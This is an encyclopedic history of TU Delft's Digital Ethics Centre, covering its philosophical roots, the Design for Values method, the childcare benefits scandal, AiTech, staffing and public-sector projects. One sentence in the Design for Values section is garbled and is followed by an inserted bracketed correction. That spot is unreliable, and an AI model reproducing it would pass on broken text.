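# The TU Delft Digital Ethics Centre: founding, institutional roots and development

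## Ethics of technology at Delft before the centre, up to 2021

The TU Delft Digital Ethics Centre is a research centre at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands. Its researchers try to turn values such as fairness and privacy into design requirements specific enough for an engineer to build to and for someone else to check. The university launched the centre publicly in May 2022, and the centre traces its method to two decades of earlier work at Delft.

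### Philosophy at a technical university

TU Delft dates from 1842 and has eight faculties, most of them for engineering and design. Its Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management combines engineering with the social sciences and the humanities. The university's philosophers work there, in the Ethics and Philosophy of Technology section. According to TU Delft's *The Ethics and Philosophy of Technology Section*, the section teaches ethics in every engineering programme, at all levels, because the university's board asked it to.

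In the mid-1990s the group had three members. Peter Kroes arrived as full professor in 1995 and joined Henk Zandvoort, who specialised in engineering ethics, and Philip Brey, who was in his first job after his doctorate. In *Recent Developments in Dutch and European Philosophy and Ethics of Technology*, Brey recalls Kroes arguing that nobody could properly understand the consequences of technology without understanding technology itself. Kroes wanted philosophers to study real engineering in empirical detail, an approach now known as the empirical turn. A new national rule requiring university research programmes to have a well-defined focus helped. The technical universities of Twente and Eindhoven independently chose philosophy of technology too.

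Kroes's programme grew out of the philosophy of science and questions about what a technical object is, and ethics did not dominate at first. One of its early projects, "The Dual Nature of Technical Artefacts", ran at Delft from 2000 to 2004 as a programme of the Dutch Research Council (NWO), a public funder. According to Eindhoven University of Technology, Wybo Houkes was one of the project's principal researchers. In 2003 the section began a single research programme, Philosophy of Technology, Design and Values, and by the time outside reviewers examined it, moral issues came first among its three subjects. Brey estimates that by 2019 ethics often made up as much as 80 per cent of research in the philosophy departments of the Dutch technical universities. He attributes this partly to funders offering far more money for ethics than for other philosophy of technology.

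The Delft figures fit that explanation. QANU's *Research Review Philosophy, 2005-2011* (2013), an assessment by five foreign philosophers for the Dutch universities' quality agency, shows that tenured research staff rose only from 3.59 full-time equivalents in 2005 to 4.07 in 2011. Temporary research staff more than doubled, from 4.43 in 2005 to 9.89 in 2010, then fell as contracts ended. Research grants paid for roughly half of all research time, and NWO funded twelve of the projects that ran in those years. Because the section's growth relied on outside funding and short contracts, the reviewers advised it to consider what would happen if funding became scarcer. By 2019 the section had more than 40 people.

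Jeroen van den Hoven came to this group from Rotterdam, where he was born in 1957. NIAS, the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study, records a doctorate and an assistant professorship at Erasmus University Rotterdam, and a fellowship in 1993-94, during which he studied what privacy, autonomy, responsibility and justice mean in an information society. Neither NIAS nor WHO's *Professor Jeroen van den Hoven*, a later biography, gives the year he moved to Delft. He was professor of ethics there by 2007, and he brought expertise in information technology that Kroes's programme had lacked.

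### The joint ethics centre

In 2007 the technical universities of Delft, Eindhoven and Twente formed a federation, 3TU, and invited their research groups to propose shared centres of excellence. The philosophers were in a strong position to apply. Delta, the Delft university newspaper, reported at the time that a national review had just given the groups at Delft and Eindhoven the top grade on all four of its criteria. Kroes, van den Hoven, Brey and Anthonie Meijers of Eindhoven founded the 3TU.Centre for Ethics and Technology (3TU.Ethics), one of six such centres. Van den Hoven directed it until 2013, followed by Brey and then Meijers. It became 4TU.Ethics after Wageningen University joined the federation in 2016, though Brey dates that change to 2018.

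The centre coordinated projects in which engineers working on a new technology also took part in research on its ethics. From 2008 it also ran a joint doctoral programme. According to QANU, the centre's work led engineering groups, other faculties and companies to pay part of the cost of several doctoral projects, a small share of the total. The network grew from 30 researchers, by van den Hoven's count in Delta, to more than 70 in 2019.

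The QANU reviewers praised the social relevance of the work, scoring it 4.5 out of 5, but found it hard to separate Delft's contribution to 3TU.Ethics from that of the other two universities. They gave Delft 3.5 for research quality, well below the earlier top grade. The lower score is weak evidence of decline, because the committee had deliberately used a stricter scale and warned against comparing the two sets of scores. The programme claimed an audience of both philosophers and engineers, and the committee wanted more evidence that the work reached both groups, and not only the few people trained in both fields.

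### The responsible innovation programme

Responsible innovation is research and policy that tries to address a technology's social and moral effects during its development. Both practical and moral concerns motivated it. TU Delft's *Spreading the Responsible Innovation Approach* lists Dutch controversies over shale gas, the electronic patient file and the smart energy meter as cases where people raised ethical questions too late, after the technology had taken shape.

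According to the same account, van den Hoven initiated NWO's programme on the subject in 2005 and chaired it until 2016. Brey describes the programme as joint work between NWO and the ethics centre, which gives van den Hoven less individual credit than the university's version does.

In a call for proposals at the end of van den Hoven's time as chair, NWO (2016) wanted ethical and societal aspects to play a part from the very start of an innovation, partly to avoid complicated adaptations later. According to Maastricht University's notice of the call, each team had to combine the humanities, social sciences and natural sciences and include at least one private partner. Large projects received a fixed €250,000, €375,000 or €500,000, and small ones €125,000.

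TU Delft says its Department of Values, Technology and Innovation, which includes the philosophy section, was "exceptionally successful" in winning these grants. It does not say how much the department received or how NWO handled applications from the chair's own department.

In 2011 van den Hoven also chaired a European Union expert group on what the EU calls responsible research and innovation. TU Delft states that the group's report was the basis for the European Commission's decision to set aside about €500 million of its research budget, Horizon 2020, for the theme. Brey claims only that the Dutch programme partly inspired the European one, though he too credits van den Hoven with successfully lobbying the Commission. The Dutch programme continued after its founder stopped chairing it. In a notice in the Dutch official gazette, NWO (2020) offered to add responsible innovation research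 to some of 22 high-tech projects it had already agreed to fund.

By then, Van den Hoven was a public figure in the field. He edited the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, won two international prizes in 2009, and chaired a national committee on privacy and big data for the Dutch minister of economic affairs in 2015-16.

### How Design for Values works

Responsible innovation requires researchers to consider ethics early, but it does not include practical guidance for engineers' daily work. Delft developed Design for Values to provide that guidance.

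Value-sensitive design, a method for taking people's values into account when designing computer systems, began in the United States, where Batya Friedman and colleagues developed it from the 1980s. Dutch researchers picked it up early. 4TU lists a 2004-2006 study, requested by the Dutch interior ministry, on accountability in government systems for managing citizens' digital identities. The Dutch title of the resulting report begins with the words for "value-sensitive design". In 2015 van den Hoven, Pieter Vermaas and Ibo van de Poel, all at Delft, edited a handbook of design methods for many values and kinds of technology.

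Delft puts particular weight on the distinction between social acceptance and moral acceptability. A product is socially accepted if the people it affects go along with it, but it may still be morally unacceptable. Friedman's school defines values broadly, as what is important to people in their lives, with a focus on ethics. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *What is Design for Values?* treats that definition as only a starting point, because people can hold values that nobody could justify, such as racist ones. Designers should consult the people a product affects and then examine what they say.

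Van den Hoven's contribution was to put the idea in engineers' terms. In a profile for the University of Amsterdam, he describes treating moral values as "non-functional requirements that can be decomposed and specified". A functional requirement states what a system must do, such as store a patient's record, while a non-functional requirement states how it must do it, such as securely or reliably. Engineers already break a requirement like reliability into smaller conditions that they can test, and van den Hoven proposed that they do the same with privacy or fairness.

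The first step in the procedure, which is easy to skip, is to decide what a value means before specifying it. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, calls this conceptualisation and illustrates it with a health app whose design depends on what privacy means. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as it can, store it anonymously and delete it after a while. If privacy means control, the app needs a screen where users choose what to share and with whom, and a database that records their choices. On a third view, privacy depends on context. Most people will share medical data with a doctor but not with an employer, so the app has to regulate where data flows, following norms that somebody must settle in advance.

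The next step is specification, for which van de Poel proposed his value hierarchy in 2013. Its three basic levels are values at the top, norms for the particular setting in the middle, and design requirements at the bottom.

His example is housing for hens. Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) describes a lecture in which he used it again. The value is animal welfare, which is too abstract to build from, so the designer asks what it requires of a henhouse and arrives at the norms that a hen should have enough living space and that there should be laying nests. "Enough" is still too vague, so the bottom level replaces it with requirements that an inspector can measure: at least 450 square centimetres of floor for each hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65 per cent of the area.

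An analyst can also use the hierarchy in the other direction, starting from an existing cage. The analyst asks what the 450 square centimetres are for, answers "living space", and then asks what the living space is for. By repeating the question, the analyst can recover the values in a design whose makers never wrote them down.

None of these steps is a deduction, however. The idea of animal welfare does not imply a figure of 450 square centimetres, which is smaller than a sheet of A4 paper, rather than 600 or 2,000. Somebody chose the figure, but it looks like a technical fact once it is in a specification. The main objection to the method is that specifying a value can remove part of its meaning or hide a disputed choice behind a number.

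In the institute's report of the lecture, the writer thought that the 2013 chapter had undervalued the choice between rival meanings of a value, and proposed adding a fourth level to the hierarchy to show that choice. A different idea of animal welfare might have led to different norms for the henhouse. Someone in the audience asked whether a designer who cared about hens should be designing a battery cage at all. Another participant remarked that what is easy to measure is not necessarily what is valuable.

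Van de Poel answers that the hierarchy makes such choices explicit. People who disagree can each draw up their own hierarchy and compare them. They may find that they share a value and a norm but disagree about the number, or that they never meant the same thing by the value. He also discussed the choice of meaning at some length in the lecture, and his 2024 account allows each of the three levels to have sublevels, which leaves room for the extra step. On the battery cage, he conceded that what to design is an important moral question and said that his approach does not cover it. Legislators had by then addressed that question, and EU law prohibited barren battery cages from 2012 (Stevenson, 2012, *European Union Legislation on the Welfare of Farm Animals*).

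This seems to me-free reading of the exchange aside, the reply deals better with hidden choices than with lost meaning.

[Correction: the sentence above is garbled and should read: "The reply deals better with hidden choices than with lost meaning."]

A written hierarchy helps critics identify what to challenge, but it cannot show that a henhouse which meets every requirement is good for hens. Van de Poel himself wrote in 2024 that there were no good methods for validating whether a design embeds the values its makers intended. He also knew of few cases in which designers had applied the approach to several values from start to finish and someone had systematically evaluated the result.

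Values can also conflict. A lighter car uses less energy, but saving weight makes it harder to fit airbags and other safety features. Van de Poel lists four ways to handle such conflicts: put the values on a common scale and look for the best total, set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets them all, specify one of the values differently, or invent something that avoids the conflict. He does not say which to prefer. Giesbers, Rijswijk and colleagues tried value-sensitive design on a farming and food robot. In *A robot with human values*, they report that it broadened the engineers' view of non-technical requirements, but they name this lack of clear guidance on conflicting values as one of five factors that limited its use.

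### The Design for Values Institute

By 2017 the method had spread beyond the philosophers. In March of that year five faculties opened the Delft Design for Values Institute. They were the faculties of architecture, civil engineering, industrial design, electrical engineering and computer science, and Technology, Policy and Management. Van den Hoven was the institute's first scientific director, and van de Poel later succeeded him.

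The Delft Design for Values Institute says the five faculties founded it because designing for values requires a mix of knowledge that few people have. For example, a philosopher can analyse justice, a designer can develop alternatives, and a water engineer knows what a dyke can do. The institute's long-term aim is for every Delft engineer, researcher and student to be able to design for values and account for their choices.

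The institute's research agenda focused on the method's weak points. *Joining Design for Values Institute*, a Delft researcher's post from the opening day, lists four themes: how to make values concrete, how to assess them, how they change and how they conflict.

In January 2020 the university made design for values the theme of its 178th anniversary and gave Friedman an honorary doctorate. In *Embracing value conflicts and dynamics as key drivers for innovation*, Vermaas (2020) reports a problem that the computer scientist Alan Hanjalic raised at a symposium on the same day. Engineers could redesign recommender systems, the software that selects what people see online, so that they no longer enclose users in information bubbles, but this would conflict with free-market economics and with citizens' autonomy to choose their own information. Vermaas noted that such conflicts seemed to lie outside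 computer engineering and asked who would then address them.

### Socially disruptive technologies

A much larger national programme, Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies, began the same month. The Dutch education ministry funded it with a €17.9 million grant from its Gravitation scheme, which supports fundamental research for ten years at a time. According to University of Twente's *Gravitation grant for innovative outlook on the social and ethical challenges*, no philosophy project had won Gravitation money before. Brey, by then at Twente, led the application, and van de Poel and Sabine Roeser of Delft were among the five main co-applicants. A 2026 job notice on University Positions reports more than 130 researchers and a combined budget of €27 million, which leaves about €9 million for the seven participating institutions to supply. The programme runs until December 2029.

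The 4TU.Federation's *Marcel Verweij (WUR) new Scientific Director 4TU.Ethics* (2022) attributes the grant to collaboration within the joint ethics centre, so the 2007 network had brought in funding as well as people. In Design for Values, a designer using a value hierarchy starts with a value and works down to the product. The new programme instead studies what happens when the product changes the value, and whether ideas such as autonomy, justice and responsibility need revision once technologies like AI have altered the life they describe. According to the job notice, a weakness of existing ethical approaches is that they focus on isolated design choices or fixed lists of values.

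Van de Poel had been working on that difficulty with a separate grant from the European Research Council. One of his examples is Google Glass, glasses with a built-in camera. People felt that the device intruded on them even when it was not recording. Privacy had come to include a claim to the space around a person, which rules and requirements written only for personal data did not cover.

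## The launch in 2022 and the university's AI strategy

On 16 May 2022 TU Delft announced that it had launched a Digital Ethics Centre "for fair and safe AI". The centre's researchers were to work with government agencies and companies on the ethics of their digital systems, using Design for Values.

### What the centre set out to do

TU Delft said the centre would explore whether transparency means the same thing in the pharmaceutical industry as in recruitment, when an algorithm is fair, and how people can use AI without sacrificing important human values. It would also explore how the Netherlands can prevent another *Toeslagenaffaire*, the childcare benefits scandal that had brought down the government a year earlier. The first question raises van de Poel's point that designers have to settle what a value means before they specify it. For example, a drug regulator may want the evidence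 behind a prediction, while a rejected job applicant may want to know why they were rejected.

The announcement named two collaborations. One was with UWV, the agency that runs Dutch unemployment and disability benefits, which wanted to collect and interpret data in an ethically responsible way. The other was with banks that hoped to use AI to find suspicious transactions. Van den Hoven said the banks had to do this "cleanly", with respect for privacy and equality. Such a system puts both values at risk because it has to examine the payments of many innocent customers and may flag some groups more often than others.

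Van den Hoven called the combination of philosophy and technology "a formula for success". Geert-Jan Houben, the university's pro-vice-rector for AI, said that the main question was what people want to do with AI, and that nobody can answer it without really understanding the technology. Kroes had made much the same argument for the empirical turn in the 1990s. The announcement gave no budget, staff numbers or end date.

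### The childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim an allowance towards childcare costs. The tax authority paid it in advance and checked later whether they qualified. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score each claim for risk, and officials examined the highest-scoring claims by hand. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials received no explanation of why a claim had scored highly.

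A high score harmed families only through the review that followed, in which officials stopped payments and looked for errors. If they found one, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution, they could reclaim the whole year's allowance. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros, and the authority refused normal payment plans to parents it considered seriously at fault. Other parents were affected because investigators suspected their childcare agency and stopped the allowances of its customers as a group.

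In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that the tax authority's use of nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. In December a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The government at first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, but by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000.

At the launch, Van den Hoven said of UWV's work that "a lot can go wrong, as was seen recently with the tax authorities". By April 2022, UWV had set up a Data Ethics Committee, which he chaired. According to TU Delft's *News & Events*, the committee's internal and external experts could advise on any data application that affected clients, whether or not UWV had asked. In June, according to the same source, the university advertised a doctoral post on data and AI in social security. The student would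 formulate design requirements for systems whose results can have serious consequences for people "already in a vulnerable position".

In March 2023 the Council of Ministers approved an Analytics Advisory Committee to advise the tax, customs and benefits services and the finance ministry on risk models and algorithms. TU Delft's *News & Events* lists van den Hoven among the committee's members. This committee too could raise questions on its own initiative.

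### What ethicists could add

In June 2022 van den Hoven gave the newspaper *Reformatorisch Dagblad* a general argument for the centre. He said AI develops so quickly that legislators and courts always lag behind, so ethics fills the gap and prepares the ground for legal rules.

The benefits scandal fits this argument poorly. Data protection law already covered the risk model, and the authority broke that law. The all-or-nothing rule came from the way officials and judges read the benefits law, so in that respect the law was part of the problem. An ethics committee might still have helped, but mainly by giving somebody the standing to object to a practice that officials and courts had accepted. The right to give unrequested advice matters more here than the ability to address problems before legislation does.

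Van den Hoven took a broader view that October in a conversation with Houben, which TU Delft published as *Developing and maintaining values in a digital society* (2022). He said that the algorithm, which people think of when they hear "AI", is a very small part of a large system that also includes people, organisations and rules. Security, he said as an example, depends as much on whether an organisation pays its guards well as on its software. On this view, removing nationality from the tax authority's model would have left most of the system unchanged, including the officials who received scores without reasons, the reclaim rule and the courts that upheld it.

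By then van den Hoven also chaired a committee for the banks that were working together on AI to combat money laundering. He stressed that both this committee and UWV's brought in data scientists, lawyers and people who knew the field. Houben added that the university had no ready-made answers and that researchers have to learn what works by testing it in practice.

Both men accepted that this way of working carries risks. Van den Hoven's answer was a process that lets an organisation make adjustments in time and, if something goes wrong, prove that it had considered the relevant issues and laws from early on. An organisation could still be good at keeping the records that protect it but bad at making the adjustments that protect the people the system affects.

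In the conversation, Van den Hoven and Houben also gave the centre's work a political purpose. Van den Hoven argued that Europe could not keep "blindly importing" technology from Silicon Valley, China or Russia, because nothing guaranteed that its makers respected European values. He said the war in Ukraine and the energy crisis had made people in Brussels more aware of this. He had also worked on a study for the European Parliament on how technologies such as 5G, AI and the Internet of Things were converging, and whether privacy law and the planned AI Act would be enough to preserve the European model. His own answer was to train engineers who understand the context they work in. Houben likewise wanted the Netherlands and Europe to make their own choices, without suppliers or shareholders dictating them.

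### Founders and starting date

The launch announcement describes the centre as an initiative of van den Hoven and does not mention the philosopher Stefan Buijsman. Buijsman calls himself its co-founder in *Dr. S.N.R. (Stefan) Buijsman*, his first-person profile on TU Delft's website. The two accounts are compatible, since van den Hoven could have proposed the centre and then set it up with Buijsman.

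Buijsman studied computer science and philosophy in Leiden and completed a doctorate in the philosophy of mathematics at Stockholm University at the age of 20. After writing a popular book on AI and philosophy, he moved into the philosophy of AI. His research at Delft is mostly about explainability, or what people need to know about an algorithm to use it responsibly. He draws on theories of knowledge and scientific explanation to write design requirements for AI tools, and works with computer scientists on new ways to explain what algorithms do.

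It is less clear whether the centre was already operating before May 2022. Its news list goes back at least to February, when Buijsman wrote a magazine column about algorithms that lack an emergency brake. In March he discussed discriminating algorithms in the same magazine, and news of van den Hoven's UWV post followed in April. These items all concern the two men's own activities, so they show that the people and at least one of the partnerships were in place before the launch, but not that the centre was already operating.

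### AiTech and meaningful human control

Van den Hoven and Buijsman had been involved in an earlier Delft programme, AiTech. AiTech began when the Dutch universities' association started a research programme on the digital society, and Karel Luyben, then rector of TU Delft, asked van den Hoven and the computer scientist Inald Lagendijk what Delft could contribute. TU Delft's *Human control of artificial intelligence* describes how van den Hoven and Lagendijk went round the campus and found AI in decision-support software, robots, drones and nearly self-driving cars. The researchers they met were enthusiastic, but when the two professors questioned them closely, most were not entirely sure how their systems worked or what an error in the input would do.

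TU Delft launched AiTech in 2018 to study meaningful human control, which means ensuring that people can direct what a system does and answer for it. Having a person review the system's output is not enough if that person can't see how it was reached. The Dutch benefits officials examined the high-scoring claims themselves, but they had little basis for overruling a score because they did not know the reasons for it.

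The programme had €2 million, half from the university's executive board and half from the faculties involved. It was to employ eight postdoctoral researchers from four faculties for two years, each dividing their time between two faculties and a shared AiTech centre. Applicants had to propose a project that would raise awareness of human control, set criteria for what such control required in a particular case, measure that control, and end in a technical application. Lagendijk complained that institutions issued codes of conduct while paying little attention to how engineers could meet them. He said he would be delighted with four or five examples of systems with clearer human control built in.

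The demand for measurable criteria closely resembles the last step of van de Poel's value hierarchy, but applied to a single value, whereas the Digital Ethics Centre later worked on many values at once. The Centre also drew on some of the same people as AiTech. A biography of Buijsman for TU Delft's online courses describes him as a researcher at AiTech.

On 1 October 2024, TU Delft opened a separate Centre for Meaningful Human Control (*Symposium and opening centre of Meaningful Human Control*, 2024). According to Mondai House of AI's *Meaningful Human Control Center*, it combines the expertise of AiTech and a national project on automated driving. AiTech therefore did not simply become the Digital Ethics Centre, since its expertise also went into this other centre.

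### The AI Initiative and its labs

In early 2020 TU Delft followed AiTech with a much larger programme, the AI Initiative, which coordinates research, teaching and innovation in AI across the university. The university planned to double its spending on AI, data and digitalisation to €70 million a year, according to *TU Delft launches first eight TU Delft AI Labs* (2020), a notice from the Leiden-Delft-Erasmus Universities alliance. In a later description of the initiative, TU Delft still presents the €70 million as an ambition and does not give its actual spending.

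Houben became pro-vice-rector for AI, data and digitalisation on 1 December 2020, to lead the initiative. He had been professor of web information systems at Delft since 2008. Leiden-Delft-Erasmus Universities' *TU Delft appoints ‘Pro Vice-Rector’ of AI, Data and Digitalisation* reports that he would also represent Delft in a regional coalition with Erasmus University Rotterdam, Leiden University and their two medical centres. One of the coalition's aims was a joint AI curriculum for all 85,000 of their students.

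The initiative worked mainly through 24 AI labs, which brought AI specialists together with researchers from other fields who wanted to use AI. The first eight started recruiting in June 2020. One of them, AidroLab, combined machine learning with water management to improve flood forecasts in cities. The last eight were due to start in March 2022, two months before the Digital Ethics Centre's launch. They included a lab on AI that helps citizens deliberate and make informed decisions under uncertainty.

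Each lab had two directors and four doctoral students on five-year contracts, which included one year for extra teaching. TU Delft set aside more than €6 million a year for the labs, or about €250,000 per lab, and expected some 150 academics to work in them. The university meant the money to help new areas of research become mature disciplines within five years and then to pay for another series of 24 labs. On that timetable, the first labs' terms ended in 2025 and the last will end in 2027.

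Houben said in the October 2022 conversation that the labs, like the ethics work, were based on bringing together people who do fundamental engineering and people who know the context. But a lab starts with a fixed team and five years of university money, whereas the centre presented itself from the beginning as a partner for outside organisations with practical problems.

### The centre's place in the university

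TU Delft's wider strategy was compatible with such work. In the *Strategic Priorities 2022-2024*, the executive board made digital society one of the university's scientific themes, alongside climate action, the energy transition, health and care, and urbanisation and mobility. It expected these themes to bring more outside research funding and closer regional cooperation. It also expected to have to deal with moral dilemmas that digitalisation would raise in the university's own teaching and operations.

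TU Delft said at the launch that the centre reflected its ambition to lead in AI and the digital society. Houben's part in the announcement linked the centre to his programme, but the university's description of the AI Initiative does not list the centre as a component. Van den Hoven belonged to the Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management while he led the centre. The centre is therefore linked to both the faculty and the AI strategy, but its formal position is unclear because neither the announcement nor its statement of purpose identifies a dean, board or pro-vice-rector to whom it reports.

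The centre also has a place at Mondai House of AI, the university's meeting point for researchers, companies, students and the public. Mondai runs lectures, workshops and hackathons and offers courses for professionals. Computable, a Dutch trade publication for the IT sector, reported from the opening that Mondai would also hold sessions for small and medium-sized businesses and was the regional coalition's first shared location in Delft. At the same event the rector, Tim van der Hagen, said that nearly 1,500 Delft academics worked on AI. In September 2025 Mondai and RoboHouse, a robotics centre, opened a joint building on campus with several start-ups, as announced in Mondai House of AI's *Grand Opening House for Robotics and AI, Data & Digitalisation* (2025).

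### The strategy by 2026

The university's leadership changed soon afterwards. Van der Hagen, rector when the AI Initiative began, chose to leave before the end of his third term. Delta reported that this would allow a new governance model to start at the beginning of 2026. Hester Bijl, who had been rector in Leiden for five years, was to succeed him on 15 January 2026, according to Leiden University (2025).

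Houben appears to have stayed on under Bijl. TU Delft's *Pro Vice Rector AI*, online in February 2026, names him as pro-vice-rector and leader of the AI Initiative. This is weak evidence, because the text is undated and repeats much of the announcement of his appointment in 2020. The board intended the strategic priorities of 2022 as a stopgap, to be followed by a plan running to 2030.

In August 2026, Mondai's website still listed the centre under ethics and AI. Mondai House of AI's *Delft Digital Ethics Centre* divides the centre's theoretical research into three themes. The first is the method itself, including how to verify that a technology embodies the values its designers intended, which van de Poel had named as a weak point. The second is moral values such as fairness, privacy and autonomy, and how technology changes people's understanding of them. The third is epistemic values, which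 concern knowledge. It covers when people can rely on a digital system and what information they need to contest or overrule its decisions.

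## Leadership, staff and project funding since 2022

By April 2024, according to TU Delft's *Our Team*, the philosopher van den Hoven was the centre's scientific director and the computer scientist Catholijn Jonker was its co-director. By December, TU Delft had added Buijsman as managing director in a Dutch version of the list.

### The directors

Van den Hoven contributes the Design for Values approach and long experience of advising governments. Besides his work for UWV, the finance ministry and the banks, he belongs to the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission. According to WHO, he joined an international commission on responsible military AI in 2024.

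Jonker studies interactive intelligence, explainable AI, and how people and machines negotiate, deliberate and decide. This research overlaps with Buijsman's work on what people need to know about an algorithm. According to TU Delft, Jonker and Buijsman published a paper in 2024 about contesting an AI system as a way to gain control over it, together with Sietze Kuilman and Luciano Cavalcante Siebert, who are also on the centre's team.

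Buijsman began studying astronomy and computer science in Leiden at 15, but dropped astronomy because he lacked the patience to repeat an experiment 20 times. He finished a master's in philosophy at 18. In Stockholm he worked with psychologists on how children learn to count, and after a few years he wanted research with a more direct effect on people's lives. He told TU Delft that this was why he moved there in May 2021, a year before the centre's launch.

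The evidence for who holds each post in late 2026 is uneven, and is strongest for van den Hoven, whom WHO's biography still described as scientific director in June 2026. The latest evidence for Buijsman is from August 2025, when a course-listing site carried Riseupp's *Pioneering Philosopher in AI Ethics and Mathematics*, which lists him as managing director and associate professor. Such sites often copy old biographies, but this one is probably more recent than TU Delft's *People*, the philosophy section's staff list, which listed him as an assistant professor in July 2024. The latest evidence for Jonker is the team list of December 2024.

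### The split from the Design for Values Institute

For most of 2022, van den Hoven directed both the new centre and the Design for Values Institute. That December, the university's executive board extended the institute for 2023 to 2027 and appointed van de Poel as its scientific director (Delft Design for Values Institute, 2022). The institute still listed van de Poel among its people in May 2026, without giving anyone's role. His term has a year to run, so he is probably still scientific director.

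The two bodies differ mainly in scope. The institute covers any technology, including water management, energy and consumer products, while the centre deals only with digital technology and does much of its work for particular outside organisations. Representatives of the institute's five faculties help to run it. For its second term, the institute aimed to consolidate its position as a leading institute in the field, win outside research funding, put Design for Values into Delft's degree programmes and become better known through a yearly theme, starting with justice in 2023.

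The boundary is much less clear in research on the method itself. Both bodies study how to specify values and how to handle conflicts between them, and they share people. Van de Poel is an affiliated researcher at the centre. Michael Klenk, a philosopher on the centre's core team, joined the institute's management board in 2022.

### Who works at the centre

TU Delft's team lists name 20 core researchers in April 2024 and 17 in December 2024, but the total number of people listed, counting everyone once, fell only from 43 to 42. Buijsman moved from the core team to the directors, and Cavalcante Siebert, listed in April as both a core researcher and an affiliate, was listed in December only as an affiliate. Juan Pablo Bermudez and Filippo Santoni de Sio were no longer listed, while Kritika Maheshwari, who works on the right to a human decision, was added. Both lists have the same three visiting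 researchers and 19 affiliates.

Most of these people also belonged to another part of the university. Of the 17 core researchers in December, 13 also appear on TU Delft's staff list for the philosophy section, as do van den Hoven and Buijsman. Antonia Sattlegger, one of the other four, lists the university's information and communication technology section as her affiliation. TU Delft similarly wrote in its 2022 advertisement for the doctoral post on social security, *PhD on responsible use of data and AI in social security*, that the position would "additionally be part of" the centre.

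The centre therefore seems to be mainly a group of existing staff, with doctoral students joining through particular projects. The staff list probably missed some later arrivals and departures, because TU Delft had the same text online in July 2024 and November 2025.

The University of Luxembourg's *ULIDE meets DDEC to explore BeNeLux collaboration on Digital Ethics* (2025) identifies part of the later team, naming four people who presented the centre's research during a visit in June 2025. Only Buijsman and Giorgia Pozzi were on the earlier lists. The other two were Perica Jovchevski, who spoke on moral responsibility for harm caused by automated systems, and Ryan Timms, who spoke on manipulative interface design.

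### Fairness in social security

The centre's best-documented project with a public body is the one with UWV. TU Delft names Eveline Jacobson and Bauke Wielinga as the project's researchers in *Applied Projects*, online in July 2024. They study how a benefits agency can use sensitive personal data fairly.

An early result was a short workshop paper from 2023, which Wielinga later expanded for the journal *AI and Ethics*. *Complex Equality and Algorithmic Fairness* starts from the statistical tests engineers use to check whether an algorithm treats two groups alike. Wielinga's example is an algorithm that flags people on unemployment benefit for fraud inspections, and he asks whether it is unfair to people without a university education.

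One test is demographic parity, which requires the algorithm to clear the same share of each group:

P(R = + | A = a) = P(R = + | A = b)

Here R is the algorithm's prediction, "+" means that it does not flag the person, and a and b are the two groups. Another test, equalized odds, also takes into account whether the prediction is right:

P(R = + | Y = y, A = a) = P(R = + | Y = y, A = b)

Y is the person's true status, and the equation has to hold both for people who followed the rules and for people who broke them. The two tests can give different results. If 2 per cent of one group and 4 per cent of the other break the rules, an algorithm that makes no mistakes passes equalized odds but fails demographic parity, because it flags the second group at twice the rate.

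The mathematics does not determine which test to use. Wielinga proposes looking first at what the algorithm distributes, following the political philosopher Michael Walzer. In Walzer's theory, each social good has its own proper criterion, and injustice arises when one good determines who gets another, as when money buys better healthcare. Wielinga would have the designer ask which goods the system distributes, by what criterion people should receive them, and what parts of society the distributor and the recipients represent. For a system already in use, the designer also asks what criterion it applies in practice.

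Wielinga takes need to be the criterion for unemployment benefit. Wrongly withholding what a person needs is a serious harm, so the designer should minimise wrongful flags for everyone. If the system cannot meet every fairness requirement, the best approximation is to compare how often it wrongly flags each group. A flag may also expose people to suspicion and distress, and how much depends on what officials do next, as in the childcare benefits scandal.

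The argument gives designers a reason to prefer one test over another, which the tests can't provide. It also has large gaps, which Wielinga acknowledges. He assumes that need is the right criterion and leaves the choice of criteria to other work. The theory deals well with class but awkwardly with race, gender and ethnicity, which are not goods that a society distributes. This is a serious limitation for a benefits agency, given that the tax authority had scored parents partly on nationality. The advertisement had promised ethical requirements for UWV's own projects, but the paper uses an invented case and goes no further than choosing a metric.

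### Projects with other public bodies

Joost Mollen's four-year doctoral project, with the province of Zuid-Holland, examines which values and norms should apply to digital experiments in "living labs" and how to govern such places. Governments and companies often try out new technology in these labs, which can be a street or neighbourhood where people go about their normal lives. This limits the damage if something goes wrong, but the people nearby are still part of a test.

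Sattlegger works with ICTU, an IT organisation within the Dutch government, on responsibility for decisions that officials make with AI advice. If an official follows a system's recommendation, it may be unclear who has to answer for the result. This is harder to settle when the official cannot meet the normal conditions for responsibility, for instance because they do not understand the advice.

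The project with the Ministry of Defence is about how people can keep meaningful control over autonomous weapons, and which other values the ministry has to protect when it uses AI. In July 2024 TU Delft said that a new doctoral student, whom it did not name, would work on this. It listed no publications for this project or for the projects with Zuid-Holland and ICTU.

In September 2022 the centre's researchers invited papers on responsibility, human control and dignity in military uses of AI for a special issue of van den Hoven's journal, *Ethics and Information Technology*. They then coordinated the academic forum at REAIM, a conference on responsible AI in the military domain, on 15 and 16 February 2023. According to TU Delft, the forum was for scholars from several disciplines to discuss the legal, ethical, philosophical and technical problems it raises. In 2024 van den Hoven joined a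 commission with the same name as the conference.

### Testing the method on public servants

Most of these projects study what a public body ought to do, but Sattlegger, Alleblas and van de Poel (2025), in *Digital ethics by design*, examined whether people in the public sector can learn to work this out themselves. They based a training programme on Design for Values and evaluated its effects on public-sector professionals. They took a systems perspective, considering the participants' organisations as well as the participants.

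The training helped foster techno-moral virtues, the study's term for roughly the good judgement and character people need to deal well with technology. The training also strengthened accountability, but its success depended on the wider organisation. This is plausible, since an official who has learned to question a risk model can do little if managers have already bought it or nobody has time to listen.

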